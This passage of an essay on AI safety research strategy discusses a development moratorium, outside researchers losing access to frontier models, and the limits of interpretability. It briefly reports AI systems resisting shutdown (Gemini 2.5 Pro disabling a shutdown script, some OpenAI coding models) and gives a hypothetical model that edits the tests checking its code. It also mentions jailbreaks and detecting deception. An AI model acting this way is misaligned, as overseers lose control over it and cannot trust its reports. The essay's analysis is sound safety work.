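How long a halt should last depends partly on whether theory is necessary. In Part 2, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi would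 also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

A short pause to improve security and training may be enough if careful engineering can solve alignment, but a pause of six weeks or even two years is unlikely to be enough if alignment requires ideas that nobody has yet.

### A moratorium that also limits research

MIRI holds the more pessimistic view and has proposed a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researcher Aaron Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The halt would last until AI development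 could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed limit. Researchers could still do a great deal below that limit. The fine-tuning experiment described earlier uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power at which monitoring begins. Experiments on the largest existing models would need large clusters, so they would take place under inspection.

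A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Suppose that each year, developers need only a third as much computing power to produce a model of the same quality. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. This is a good reason for the agreement to restrict research too. According to Lotz, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become. Better training methods would not loosen that limit, but enforcing it would require a reliable measure of a model's capability.

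MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, such as work on training powerful models on consumer hardware. Research done with only pen and paper is not automatically exempt, because the prohibition depends on what a result would make possible.

A regulator would readily allow some theoretical research. A proof that a certain design cannot be corrigible does not make any system more capable, and a proof about which claims a debate can settle seems nearly as safe. Theories of how networks learn are riskier, because someone who knows when useful structures form can probably train a network with less computing power. Agent foundations includes both kinds of work. Its research on corrigibility would be easy to defend, but a practical theory of how agents learn and plan might be what a regulator wanted to prevent.

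Theorists don't need large clusters, so monitoring the use of chips would not detect banned theoretical research. A government would have to rely on laws, inspections and people who report violations. Law-abiding theorists might avoid any topic near the boundary. Others might work in secret, without colleagues to check their work for mistakes.

Overly broad limits on research could prevent the work that would show when the moratorium can safely end. A panel that could license borderline projects and restrict the publication of dangerous results would be better than a general ban on theory. The panel would have to include theorists, since few others could tell which results were dangerous. That would give a small field considerable power over what its members may study.

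### Deciding when to lift the ban

Under a long, secure moratorium, theoretical research has no time limit, and the main problem becomes how to tell whether it is safe to resume training.

OpenAI's engineers could answer that question in September by closing a gap and attacking the system again. The governments behind a moratorium would be asking it about AI systems that nobody had built, and the ban would prevent anyone from building one to test. Experiments on weaker models are relevant only if we have some reason to think their results carry over to stronger ones.

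Without such a reason, governments could still lift the ban in stages. They might raise the limit tenfold, let researchers study the resulting models for two years, and raise it again if nothing alarming appeared. This would work well if dangerous behaviour always appeared first in a mild form that researchers could recognise and correct, but if a model at some stage could hide its intentions, the first clear evidence of failure might come too late. Lifting the ban in stages would be much safer if researchers had a theory for predicting when failures will appear in a mild form first as models become more capable.

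Alignment might count as solved once people know that their safety process will converge, meaning that repeated rounds of testing, correction and retraining will lead to a safe system even if the current one still has faults. Lifting the ban would not require proof that every future system is safe.

A simple model shows what they would have to know. Let *m* stand for the amount of misalignment in one generation of AI systems, and suppose that each generation helps people align the next. Then

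*m*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *m*ₙ + *c*

where *k* measures how much of the old misalignment passes to the next generation and *c* is new misalignment that nobody detects. If *k* is below 1, the process converges to *c*/(1 − *k*). If *k* is above 1, misalignment grows.

| | After 2 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.9, *c* = 0 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| *k* = 1.1, *c* = 0 | 1.21 | 2.59 |

The table starts from a misalignment of 1. After two generations, someone using a noisy measurement could easily confuse the two cases, though one ends in safety and the other in disaster. Convergence doesn't guarantee safety either. If *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.02, misalignment settles at 0.2, which might still be catastrophic.

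No real system has a single number for its misalignment, but the two unknowns correspond to different kinds of research. Experimenters can estimate *k* for the models they have, but they need a theory of learning or supervision to argue that *k* stays below 1 for stronger models. They cannot measure *c* directly, since it consists of what their tests miss. Some researchers try to bound *c* by estimating rare failures from a network's weights. Those working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove convergence.

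Deciding to lift a moratorium probably requires some theory, but much less than a complete theory of agents. At a minimum, the people deciding need to know which evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, and what result would show that they were wrong. Agent foundations would be most useful for defining the safe system the process is supposed to reach. If failures developed slowly and visibly over several stages, experiments could provide most of the other knowledge needed.

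Theory has a political advantage here. The United States and China may not trust each other's experiments, especially on secret models, but mathematicians in both countries can check the same proof. The two countries would still have to agree, partly from experimental evidence, that the proof's assumptions describe real systems, but the proof would at least make clear what they disagreed about.

Developers would also be more likely to use the theory, which is the fourth factor in the model of usefulness. A company in a race can ignore a theory that slows it down. Under a moratorium, every company that wanted to train a larger model would have a reason to fund research that could meet the condition for lifting the ban. It would also have a reason to support whichever theory was easiest to satisfy, so governments should settle the standard of proof before anyone knows which company would benefit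 from it.

A developer that keeps training faces a version of this problem too. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic could not build AI safely, but that promise is only as reliable as the company's ability to recognise when this is the case.

### If the halt ends early

A moratorium could end long before anyone met such a condition. A new government might withdraw, a member might cheat, or a company might persuade officials that its latest tests were good enough. An early end would be especially dangerous if hardware had kept improving, as Belrose feared. If the computing power available for one training run doubled every year, a developer could start a run 16 times as large as before immediately after a four-year ban, with no intermediate models to learn from.

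The risk that a moratorium will collapse is a reason to prefer work that produces useful results along the way. Suppose a moratorium has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and that only work completed before the collapse counts. A ten-year project then has about a 35 percent chance of finishing. If theorists can divide it into five consecutive two-year projects, each worth a fifth as much, they can expect about 56 percent of the total value.

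Some theory can't be split into smaller results this way. If the ten-year result would be worth more than about 1.6 times the five smaller ones combined, it is the better choice despite the risk. A method that bounds rare failures in large networks might well be worth that much. A field with several groups can do some of both, and researchers should keep a clear record of their definitions and failed approaches even on long projects, so that other people or AI systems can continue the work if time suddenly becomes short.

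In a short pause with no fixed end date, theorists should start with the work that needs experimenters' help. A developer's staff have time to answer theorists' questions while the next model is on hold, but may have none the week training resumes. Proofs can wait until after the pause because theorists can finish them without that help.

Existing models would remain available for years during a long moratorium, so testing theories on them would be less urgent at the start. It would be more urgent to agree on what evidence would justify lifting the ban, and to train enough people to produce and judge that evidence. If pressure to resume became strong before there was an agreed standard, officials would probably rely on whichever tests the newest models happened to pass.

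## Researchers lose access to frontier models

In this scenario, researchers outside the AI companies, such as university groups, nonprofits and independent evaluators, lose access to frontier models. The models keep improving and the companies' own staff can still experiment on them, so only outsiders face a stall. The *access gap* is the difference between what a developer's staff and outside researchers can use, both in which models and in what they can do with them. Outsiders usually lose only some kinds of access. They may still be able to question a model after losing the ability to train it or look inside it, so the effect on research depends on which kinds of access remain.

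### What each kind of access permits

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how researchers accessed models in 66 AI safety papers. Of the 44 papers on alignment methods or interpretability, 25 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, 17 used open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied only on a company's API, the interface through which outsiders send a model text and receive its output, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluation did.

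| Access | What researchers can do with it | What becomes hard or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Test what a model can do and how it behaves | Almost all research on that model |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out hidden abilities, try training methods, study how a narrow lesson generalises | Most experiments on alignment methods |
| Internal activations (the values a network computes as it runs) | Look for signs of deception, change part of a computation and see what follows | Most interpretability research |
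| Weights | All of the above without the developer's help, and estimates of rare failures | Fully independent research on the model |
| Training records | Find out which data or training stage produced a behaviour | Explanations of why a model behaves as it does |

The counts probably overstate how much research needs inside access. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from AI companies and a few safety organisations, whose staff may have used their own models for convenience. But seven of the twelve researchers interviewed, all of them academics, said that access often determined which projects they could do. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of variables, such as when it is told that *x* stands for one word and *y* for another. The best open models of the time struggled with this, and the researcher doubted it was worth looking for a mechanism in a model that couldn't do the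 task.

Researchers who lack a model's training records may base a study on a false assumption. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not trained the model that way, which undermined the explanation.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access for outside evaluators into three levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can question the model, read its reasoning, switch off its safety filters and try versions without safety training. At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. AL3 adds full access to activations and detailed information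 about the training data. The weights can stay on the developer's servers at all three levels.

Even AL1 provides more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly offer AL2 already, but as of January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3 methods on a closed model.

Moving from AL1 to AL2 can greatly reduce the number of queries a researcher needs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a particular question once in every 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only read its answers needs about a million samples to estimate that rate to within roughly 10 percent. If the researcher can also see token probabilities, one query is enough, though they still have to think of the question.

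### How researchers lose access

A company can keep its best model to itself or limit it to a few customers. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but reserved Mythos 5, a version of the same system, for vetted organisations, as Business Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5, limits access to advanced Mythos model* reports. These organisations were mostly cybersecurity experts and infrastructure providers. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from that summer, lists a wide range of outside groups working on AI safety, including theorists. As far as its author knew, almost none of them had access to the strongest models.

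Anthropic went further in November by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was separate from its delay in pretraining. Anthropic's *Announcements* shows that it had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the news, so outsiders had a recent model to work with. They will fall further behind if the hold continues while Anthropic's internal models improve. Some of Anthropic's own researchers may also have been waiting for access, since UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

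Researchers can also lose access to a model that is commercially available. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or AI model design as risky, they send it to an older, weaker model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. This is a minor problem for a theorist who wants help with a proof, since the older model may be good enough, but a researcher studying the new model needs answers from that model.

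Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average (RTTNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 With Advanced AI* (2026)). The average could be that low even if the safeguards triggered in every session run by a safety researcher. If one session in 200 came from a safety researcher, those sessions would add only half a percentage point to the average.

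*Model access for third-parties* reported hearing no complaints about refusals and guessed that safeguards would contribute little to the gap. Several commenters then described problems, and one said that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their work on AI control. A strategy researcher at Forethought found that Fable blocked requests reasonably often, even when the task was only to review documents and think an argument through. Another commenter reported refusals on anything involving pretraining, including work on toy models, which theories of how networks learn draw on. Others had no such trouble. The complaints may be partly out of date, because Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*.

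Even evaluators whom the companies invite in can lack time and capacity. In July, some testers told reporters that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers, and its usage caps ruled out large tests. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had one week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

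The length of access determines how rare a failure evaluators can rule out. At one test per second, an evaluator can run about 600,000 tests in a week. If the model passes them all, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above roughly one in 200,000 with 95 percent confidence. Four weeks without a failure would lower that limit to about one in 800,000.

Cost can be just as limiting. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens. The three million tests needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure would cost $150,000 at 1,000 tokens per answer, and $15 million if each test had an agent produce 100,000 tokens. A well-funded nonprofit might be able to afford $150,000, but few university groups could.

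Some restrictions have good security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from outside access, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that persists after a project ends. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. Token probabilities, for example, can spare researchers from drawing a million samples, but an outsider can also use them to work out parts of a network's design.

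Employees pose these risks too. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that giving access to about one outsider for every five employees who have it probably wouldn't add much risk. The commenter also expected companies to want interfaces that stay safe even if an employee is an adversary. Once a company has built these for its staff, extending them to outsiders becomes easier.

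### How far the loss had gone by the end of 2026

Most outsiders never had the deeper kinds of access to closed models, so in that sense this scenario began years ago. In 2026, access to the models' text output, which outsiders could previously take for granted, became less reliable. At the end of the year, they could still buy answers from very strong models. I would call this a partial stall, most severe for research that needs a model's internals or touches on a topic the safeguards cover.

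*Model access for third-parties* put the chance that the mid-2026 generation would be the last one widely available at "maybe 10%". A commenter doubted even that, since companies need better models to sell to keep their revenue growing. Commercial pressure is a fairly good reason to expect Anthropic's hold to end, especially now that the company has shareholders to satisfy. But this pressure only protects access that makes money, and a model's activations have very few customers compared with the millions for its answers.

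One sign of a deeper loss of access would be a growing delay between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release. Another would be important safety claims about models that nobody outside the company had examined. A third would be outside researchers still publishing plenty of papers, but mostly about systems a year or more behind the frontier.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

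Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, read its activations and change its weights without asking permission. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At the recent pace of Epoch's capabilities index, four months is about five points, or roughly two record-setting models.

Open-weight models are further behind the companies' internal models. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Adding the four-month lag of open-weight models behind public ones puts them seven to ten months behind. If a new kind of misbehaviour first appeared inside a company in January, outsiders could expect to find it in an open-weight model between August and November. They would then need several more months to run an experiment.

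This delay hardly matters for questions about neural networks in general. Researchers can use open-weight models to test whether a theory predicts when structures form in training, or whether a method for estimating rare failures works better than sampling. They can train such a model to deceive and test whether a detector can identify the deception. Open-weight models also work well for experiments on how one bad behavior spreads to others. Charnock and colleagues note that the best evidence for the value of full internal access comes from open models.

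Some questions can only be answered with the newest system. Researchers can't learn from an open-weight model whether a company's next release will sabotage its overseers, because the company uses different training data and rewards. They also can't use open models to study an ability those models lack. Debate theorists can use two open models to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, but not whether people can supervise the strongest existing system.

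Open-weight models may not remain a useful substitute for frontier models, because that depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights that are very expensive to produce.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded in the companies, as Amodei proposes, would have much better access. UNN reports that in October Anthropic agreed to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices. Such access let METR estimate Anthropic's acceleration, which outsiders could not have done from public models. However, Anthropic's redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

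Embedding evaluators in companies restores access for a handful of people, but their job is to check a company's claims about danger, which leaves little time for open-ended alignment experiments. They may also not be allowed to use the model they study for other research. METR had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions for its evaluation before release, but the discussion of *Model access for third-parties* distinguishes this from using the best models to speed up one's own research. Bucknall and Trager also warn that researchers who receive sensitive information may be unable to publish results that rely on it.

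Researchers also find it harder to stay independent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". A legal right to access would protect researchers' independence more than a friendlier company would.

A few insiders also can't replace the researchers outside. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company when it matters most. Even people who now work at a frontier company probably won't be at the leading one then, and if they are, that company may have limited its best model to a small internal group.

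### What outside theorists gain and lose

Theoretical research stays as urgent as before when outside researchers lose access to frontier models, because the companies keep building stronger ones. For many researchers outside the companies, theory becomes a better choice than experiments, but only because experiments have become harder to do.

Theorists can still look for flaws in a company's published safety argument without its permission, and the company can't punish them by closing an account they don't depend on. This advantage matters if every experimenter has to stay on good terms with the developers, because someone should be free to say things the developers don't want to hear.

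But theorists now depend on AI too. In the earlier example, a theorist with AI help on proofs alone had a 0.30 chance of finishing in three years, and adding help with finding definitions raised that to 0.80. If only companies' internal models can help with definitions, a theorist outside those companies still has a 0.30 chance.

A constant delay in access could also do more damage over time. *Model access for third-parties* uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts of how many times faster AI will make software research. The insiders' advantage is the speed-up from the best internal model divided by the speed-up from an older one.

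| Forecast date | Speed-up from the best internal model | Insiders' advantage if outsiders are 3 months behind | Insiders' advantage if outsiders are 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 1.4 | about 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | about 9 | about 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | about 20 | about 190 |

The later figures are very speculative and, according to the post, probably overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software development. Agent foundations is probably an extreme example of such work. Still, the trend is bad news for the plan to leave half-finished theories for AI systems to complete. If the first system able to complete them exists for only six months before the decisive moment, outsiders who are six months behind couldn't use it in time.

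### Getting developers to use outside theory

An outside theorist also has to persuade a developer to use a result that its own staff didn't produce. The staff may reasonably doubt that the result applies to their model, and the theorist has no way to check. Using the result might also delay a release or take computing power from another project. A company's own experimenter has an easier time because they have tested the idea on the company's model and can argue for it internally.

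Suppose a company's newest model occasionally edits the tests that check its code. An experimenter inside the company compares saved copies of the model from different stages of training and finds that the behavior appeared after a batch of carelessly graded tasks. She improves the grading and retrains the model, and the behavior disappears. The work takes three months, and the next release includes her fix. However, she can't tell whether a stronger model would find a subtler way to cheat.

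A theorist outside the company asks when imperfect grading teaches a network to cheat in general. After two years, he proves that, in a simplified network, cheating spreads once the share of badly graded tasks passes a threshold, and the prediction holds up on an open-weight model. The company could use his result to work out how good its grading must be for models it hasn't trained yet, a question the experimenter's fix leaves open. But he doesn't know whether the threshold is right for the company's models, because he doesn't have the models or their training records.

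An experimenter with access to the model might be able to test a theorist's prediction in an afternoon. The theorist should therefore write the prediction as a small program that reads a training record and returns yes or no. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal that would suit this well, in which outsiders write code using mock data and the developer then runs it on the real system. There is also a precedent for a developer sharing only a short answer. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, without sharing those results.

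That afternoon could determine whether theory was a sensible choice for him. In the earlier example, a year of theory produced 2 units of safety, and a stall cut the output of a year of experiments from 5 units to 1. Suppose that losing access also lowers the chance that his theory fits real systems from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance that developers use it from 0.25 to 0.15. A year of theory then produces only 0.9 units, slightly less than the 1 unit from experiments on open-weight models. If the experimenter's check raises the chance of a fit back to 0.4, theory produces 1.2 units and is the better choice, even if the chance that developers use it stays at 0.15.

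An outsider considering theory should therefore look for someone inside a company willing to run such a check, preferably before spending two years on the proof. Agent foundations researchers often can't do this because they have no prediction to test yet. They have to rely more on other theorists to find their mistakes, and on evaluators or regulators to ask developers why they ignored a sound result.

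## A plateau in interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. In this scenario, AI models keep getting more capable. Researchers can still inspect every number inside them, but further study of those numbers, whether by a company's own staff or by outsiders, does little to help make the models safe.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability has already plateaued, partly because they want different things from it. Some have the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering a network well enough to give assurances about it, for example that no part of it plans to deceive its overseers. Others have the more modest aim of using a network's internals to get better results on particular safety tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. A method that reveals 90 percent of what a model is thinking would be a great success for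 the modest aim, but it might be of very little use for the ambitious one, because a deception could be in the other 10 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders

The field's biggest bet on the ambitious aim was the *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents each token it reads, at every layer, as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers think the network instead represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, and that the directions overlap because there are more concepts than numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

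1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train an encoder to turn each activation *x* into a much longer list of values *f*₁, *f*₂, …, called latents, most of which are zero.
3. At the same time, they train a decoder to rebuild the activation as *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant and each *d* is the direction that belongs to one latent.
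4. They read the passages in which a latent is most active and give it a label, such as "questions" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

The training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* × (number of active latents)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second makes the autoencoder represent each activation with only a few latents, in the hope that each latent will match a concept a person can recognise. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two.

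Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers judged autoencoders mostly by these two terms. Both can improve without the latents becoming easier to understand. Suppose an autoencoder has 100 latents, of which five are active on an average token. The second term is the same whether every latent is active 5 percent of the time or five latents are always active and the other 95 never are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that real autoencoders had latents that were active very often and seemed to mean nothing. The team largely removed these latents by penalizing the square of each latent's activation frequency.

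### What Google DeepMind found

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team listed scaling these autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. By the spring of 2025, Smith and colleagues had tested whether the autoencoders were useful for anything. They reasoned that if a technique would eventually help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible.

Their task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. They took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. They made other harmful requests harmless without removing the alarming words, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The detectors were trained on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850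 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

The baseline was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | On familiar data | On new datasets and jailbreaks |
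|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder latent | Could not fit the training data | Below the probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activation | About 0.002 lower or less | 0.048 lower |

The team had expected the opposite, because a probe can rely on accidental features of its training data and they thought a detector built from a few meaningful concepts would be less prone to this. The last row suggests they were wrong partly because the autoencoder discards some of the information about harmful intent. On new data, this raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the loss only to 0.039.

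The autoencoders did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The probe probably benefited from this correction too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

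Smith and colleagues did not think their own results alone justified a change of direction, but other groups had found similar failures when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. The combined evidence persuaded the team to give this research a lower priority.

### From one method to a whole aim

Later in 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

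The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and saw several obstacles. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the reconstruction error did not appear to be going away. When an experimenter disables one component of a network, others may take over its function, so the experiment understates how much the component mattered. Models also now reason at length and use tools, so the computation behind a single action is far longer than it used to be.

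Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk the day after the announcement that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its reconstruction scores, and much more once it asked what the technique could do. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are quite good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but that simple tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His favourite example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where a direction computed from a single pair of prompts worked best for suppressing a model's recognition that it was being tested.

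Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems when it disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. However, Google DeepMind notes that another organisation found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after this clarification, and the team could not examine those models to find out why.

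Nanda had lowered his ambitions before the announcement. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he described moving from a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal to a high chance of it being a medium-sized one. He still wanted tools that could detect deception with moderate reliability, but he did not expect interpretability or any other single approach to make people confident that a model was safe.

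### Is pragmatic interpretability a trap?

One critic argues that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers who work with a model's internals need a lot of time and tools, but their results have to compete with those of methods that ignore the internals and need much less of both. Projects survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critic expects improvement on the metric to eventually become the only kind of progress anyone recognises.

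The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The tool can be useful, but the description may include reasoning that the activation does not contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which sentence. The tool could therefore seem to show that a model was thinking about deception when the describing model had made that up.

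Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting what will happen when someone changes a particular direction. The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and miss every strategic lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, describes over-optimising for proxies as the approach's main risk.

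The criticism is strongest for research that takes years to produce results. Google DeepMind recommends checking after about two weeks of exploration whether an idea helps with a proxy task, and it holds work on toy models to a higher standard because toy models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. These rules are sensible for experimenters, but they would have stopped most mathematical theories of neural networks early, since such theories usually begin with networks too small to be of practical interest. The team says it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory or ambitious reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked, and that some of the field should keep doing basic science. But someone else would have to fund the years of work needed to produce a method that could be tested.

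### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, a group at Anthropic published the best evidence so far that the study of internals had not run out of discoveries. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model could put into words if someone asked. They measured how a tiny change to an activation at one layer changes the network's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

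*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and token *t*. The Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for matrices like *J*ₗ, multiplies an activation by *J*ₗ and then applies the model's usual conversion from final activations to words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

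When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word was in the text.

The researchers also tested whether these representations affect what the model does. They split each concept's representation into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one of the two parts for the corresponding part of a different sport's representation. Swapping the small part put the new answer among the model's top five on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept the model from using these representations, it still conversed normally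 but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

Nanda reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The evidence persuaded him that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he planned to try the lens on Google's Gemini. He and two junior researchers had already repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They reproduced the main effects, though some were weak. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, but he thought mistakes in the replication or a weaker model could be the reason. In a test of factual reasoning, changing the model's final answer worked better than changing the intermediate step, so the test did not show that the model was using that step.

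He rated the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, and it takes fewer resources to build. He was impressed that its output suggested a model had recognised planted instructions in its search results, an explanation he would not have thought of himself. But the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and he expected it to miss important things and produce false positives. So he recommended it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

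### A plateau of one aim

The evidence supports a plateau in sparse autoencoders as researchers built them up to 2025, but not in interpretability as a whole. Linear probes work well, need little compute and may already be good enough to help monitor frontier models, and the Jacobian lens revealed something about how models reason that few people had expected. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were pursuing the modest aim of pragmatic interpretability.

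The ambitious aim has worse prospects. Finding a working memory that accounts for less than a tenth of a model's activity is valuable, but people cannot give assurances about a model without knowing what the other nine tenths might do. No published method comes close to explaining a frontier model completely, and models are getting larger and reasoning for longer. A few years of slow progress suggests that more effort of the same kind is unlikely to achieve the aim before much more capable systems arrive, though it does not prove the aim is impossible.

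If the whole field plateaued, new methods would repeatedly fail to beat simple probes, and probes that worked on one generation of models would stop working on the next, even after researchers retrained the probes. Discoveries like the working memory would fail to replicate on other companies' models. None of this was true of the field as a whole at the end of 2026, though the mixed results on Qwen are a reason to keep checking.

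### What theory could supply

Interpretability researchers often have several explanations for the same result and no agreed way to choose between them. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from research on editing a model's knowledge. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another, but a later test suggested that it had only added a much stronger one. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome.

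The autoencoder results are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their autoencoders had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it. Looking back, they were not sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten a probe. With a theory of how networks represent concepts, they could have known what result to expect before they spent most of a year on the method.

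A useful theory would therefore define a good explanation precisely enough to show when one is incomplete. It would also give reasons to expect a finding to hold outside the cases researchers examined. The probe's score of 0.999 shows that it handles two unfamiliar jailbreaks on one model. The score is weak evidence about how the probe would perform on a model that hides its intentions from it, and more tests on today's models cannot settle that question. Singular learning theory mainly addresses why a structure forms and whether it will persist, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on defining a good explanation.

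### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how complicated the network is.

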